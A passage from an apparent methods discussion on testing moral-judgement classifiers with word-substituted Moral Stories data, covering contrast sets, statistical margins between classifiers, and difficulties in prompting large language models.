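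A large fall on those stories would not be a fault in the classifier, since people couldn't judge the scrambled versions either. The experiment can show that a classifier uses its knowledge of words, but not how well. To measure that, the tester would have to add contrast sets in plain English, with edits that keep "steal" but reverse the judgement, such as "Sam steals back his own wallet".

The numbers in Moral Stories are just large enough. If two classifiers are each about 80% accurate on 2,000 test examples, the typical chance deviation of the difference between them is

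√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 2000) = 1.3 percentage points

so differences below about 2.5 points would mean little. Splitting the test set into stories with and without shared words widens that margin, and so would the variation between training runs and between lists.

Testing a current large language model from a prompt would be harder. The model has to work out the list of replacements from the prompt's examples, and moral stories use a wide vocabulary. If a test story contains five replaced words and each has a 60% chance of appearing in the examples, all five will appear in only 0.6⁵ = 8% of cases. The tester could pick examples that share words with the test story, as Fang and colleagues did, or replace only a few hundred common words. A model that reasons before it answers might also guess the hidden words from the rest of the story. The tester could read its written reasoning for an early sign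 of whether it had tried to.
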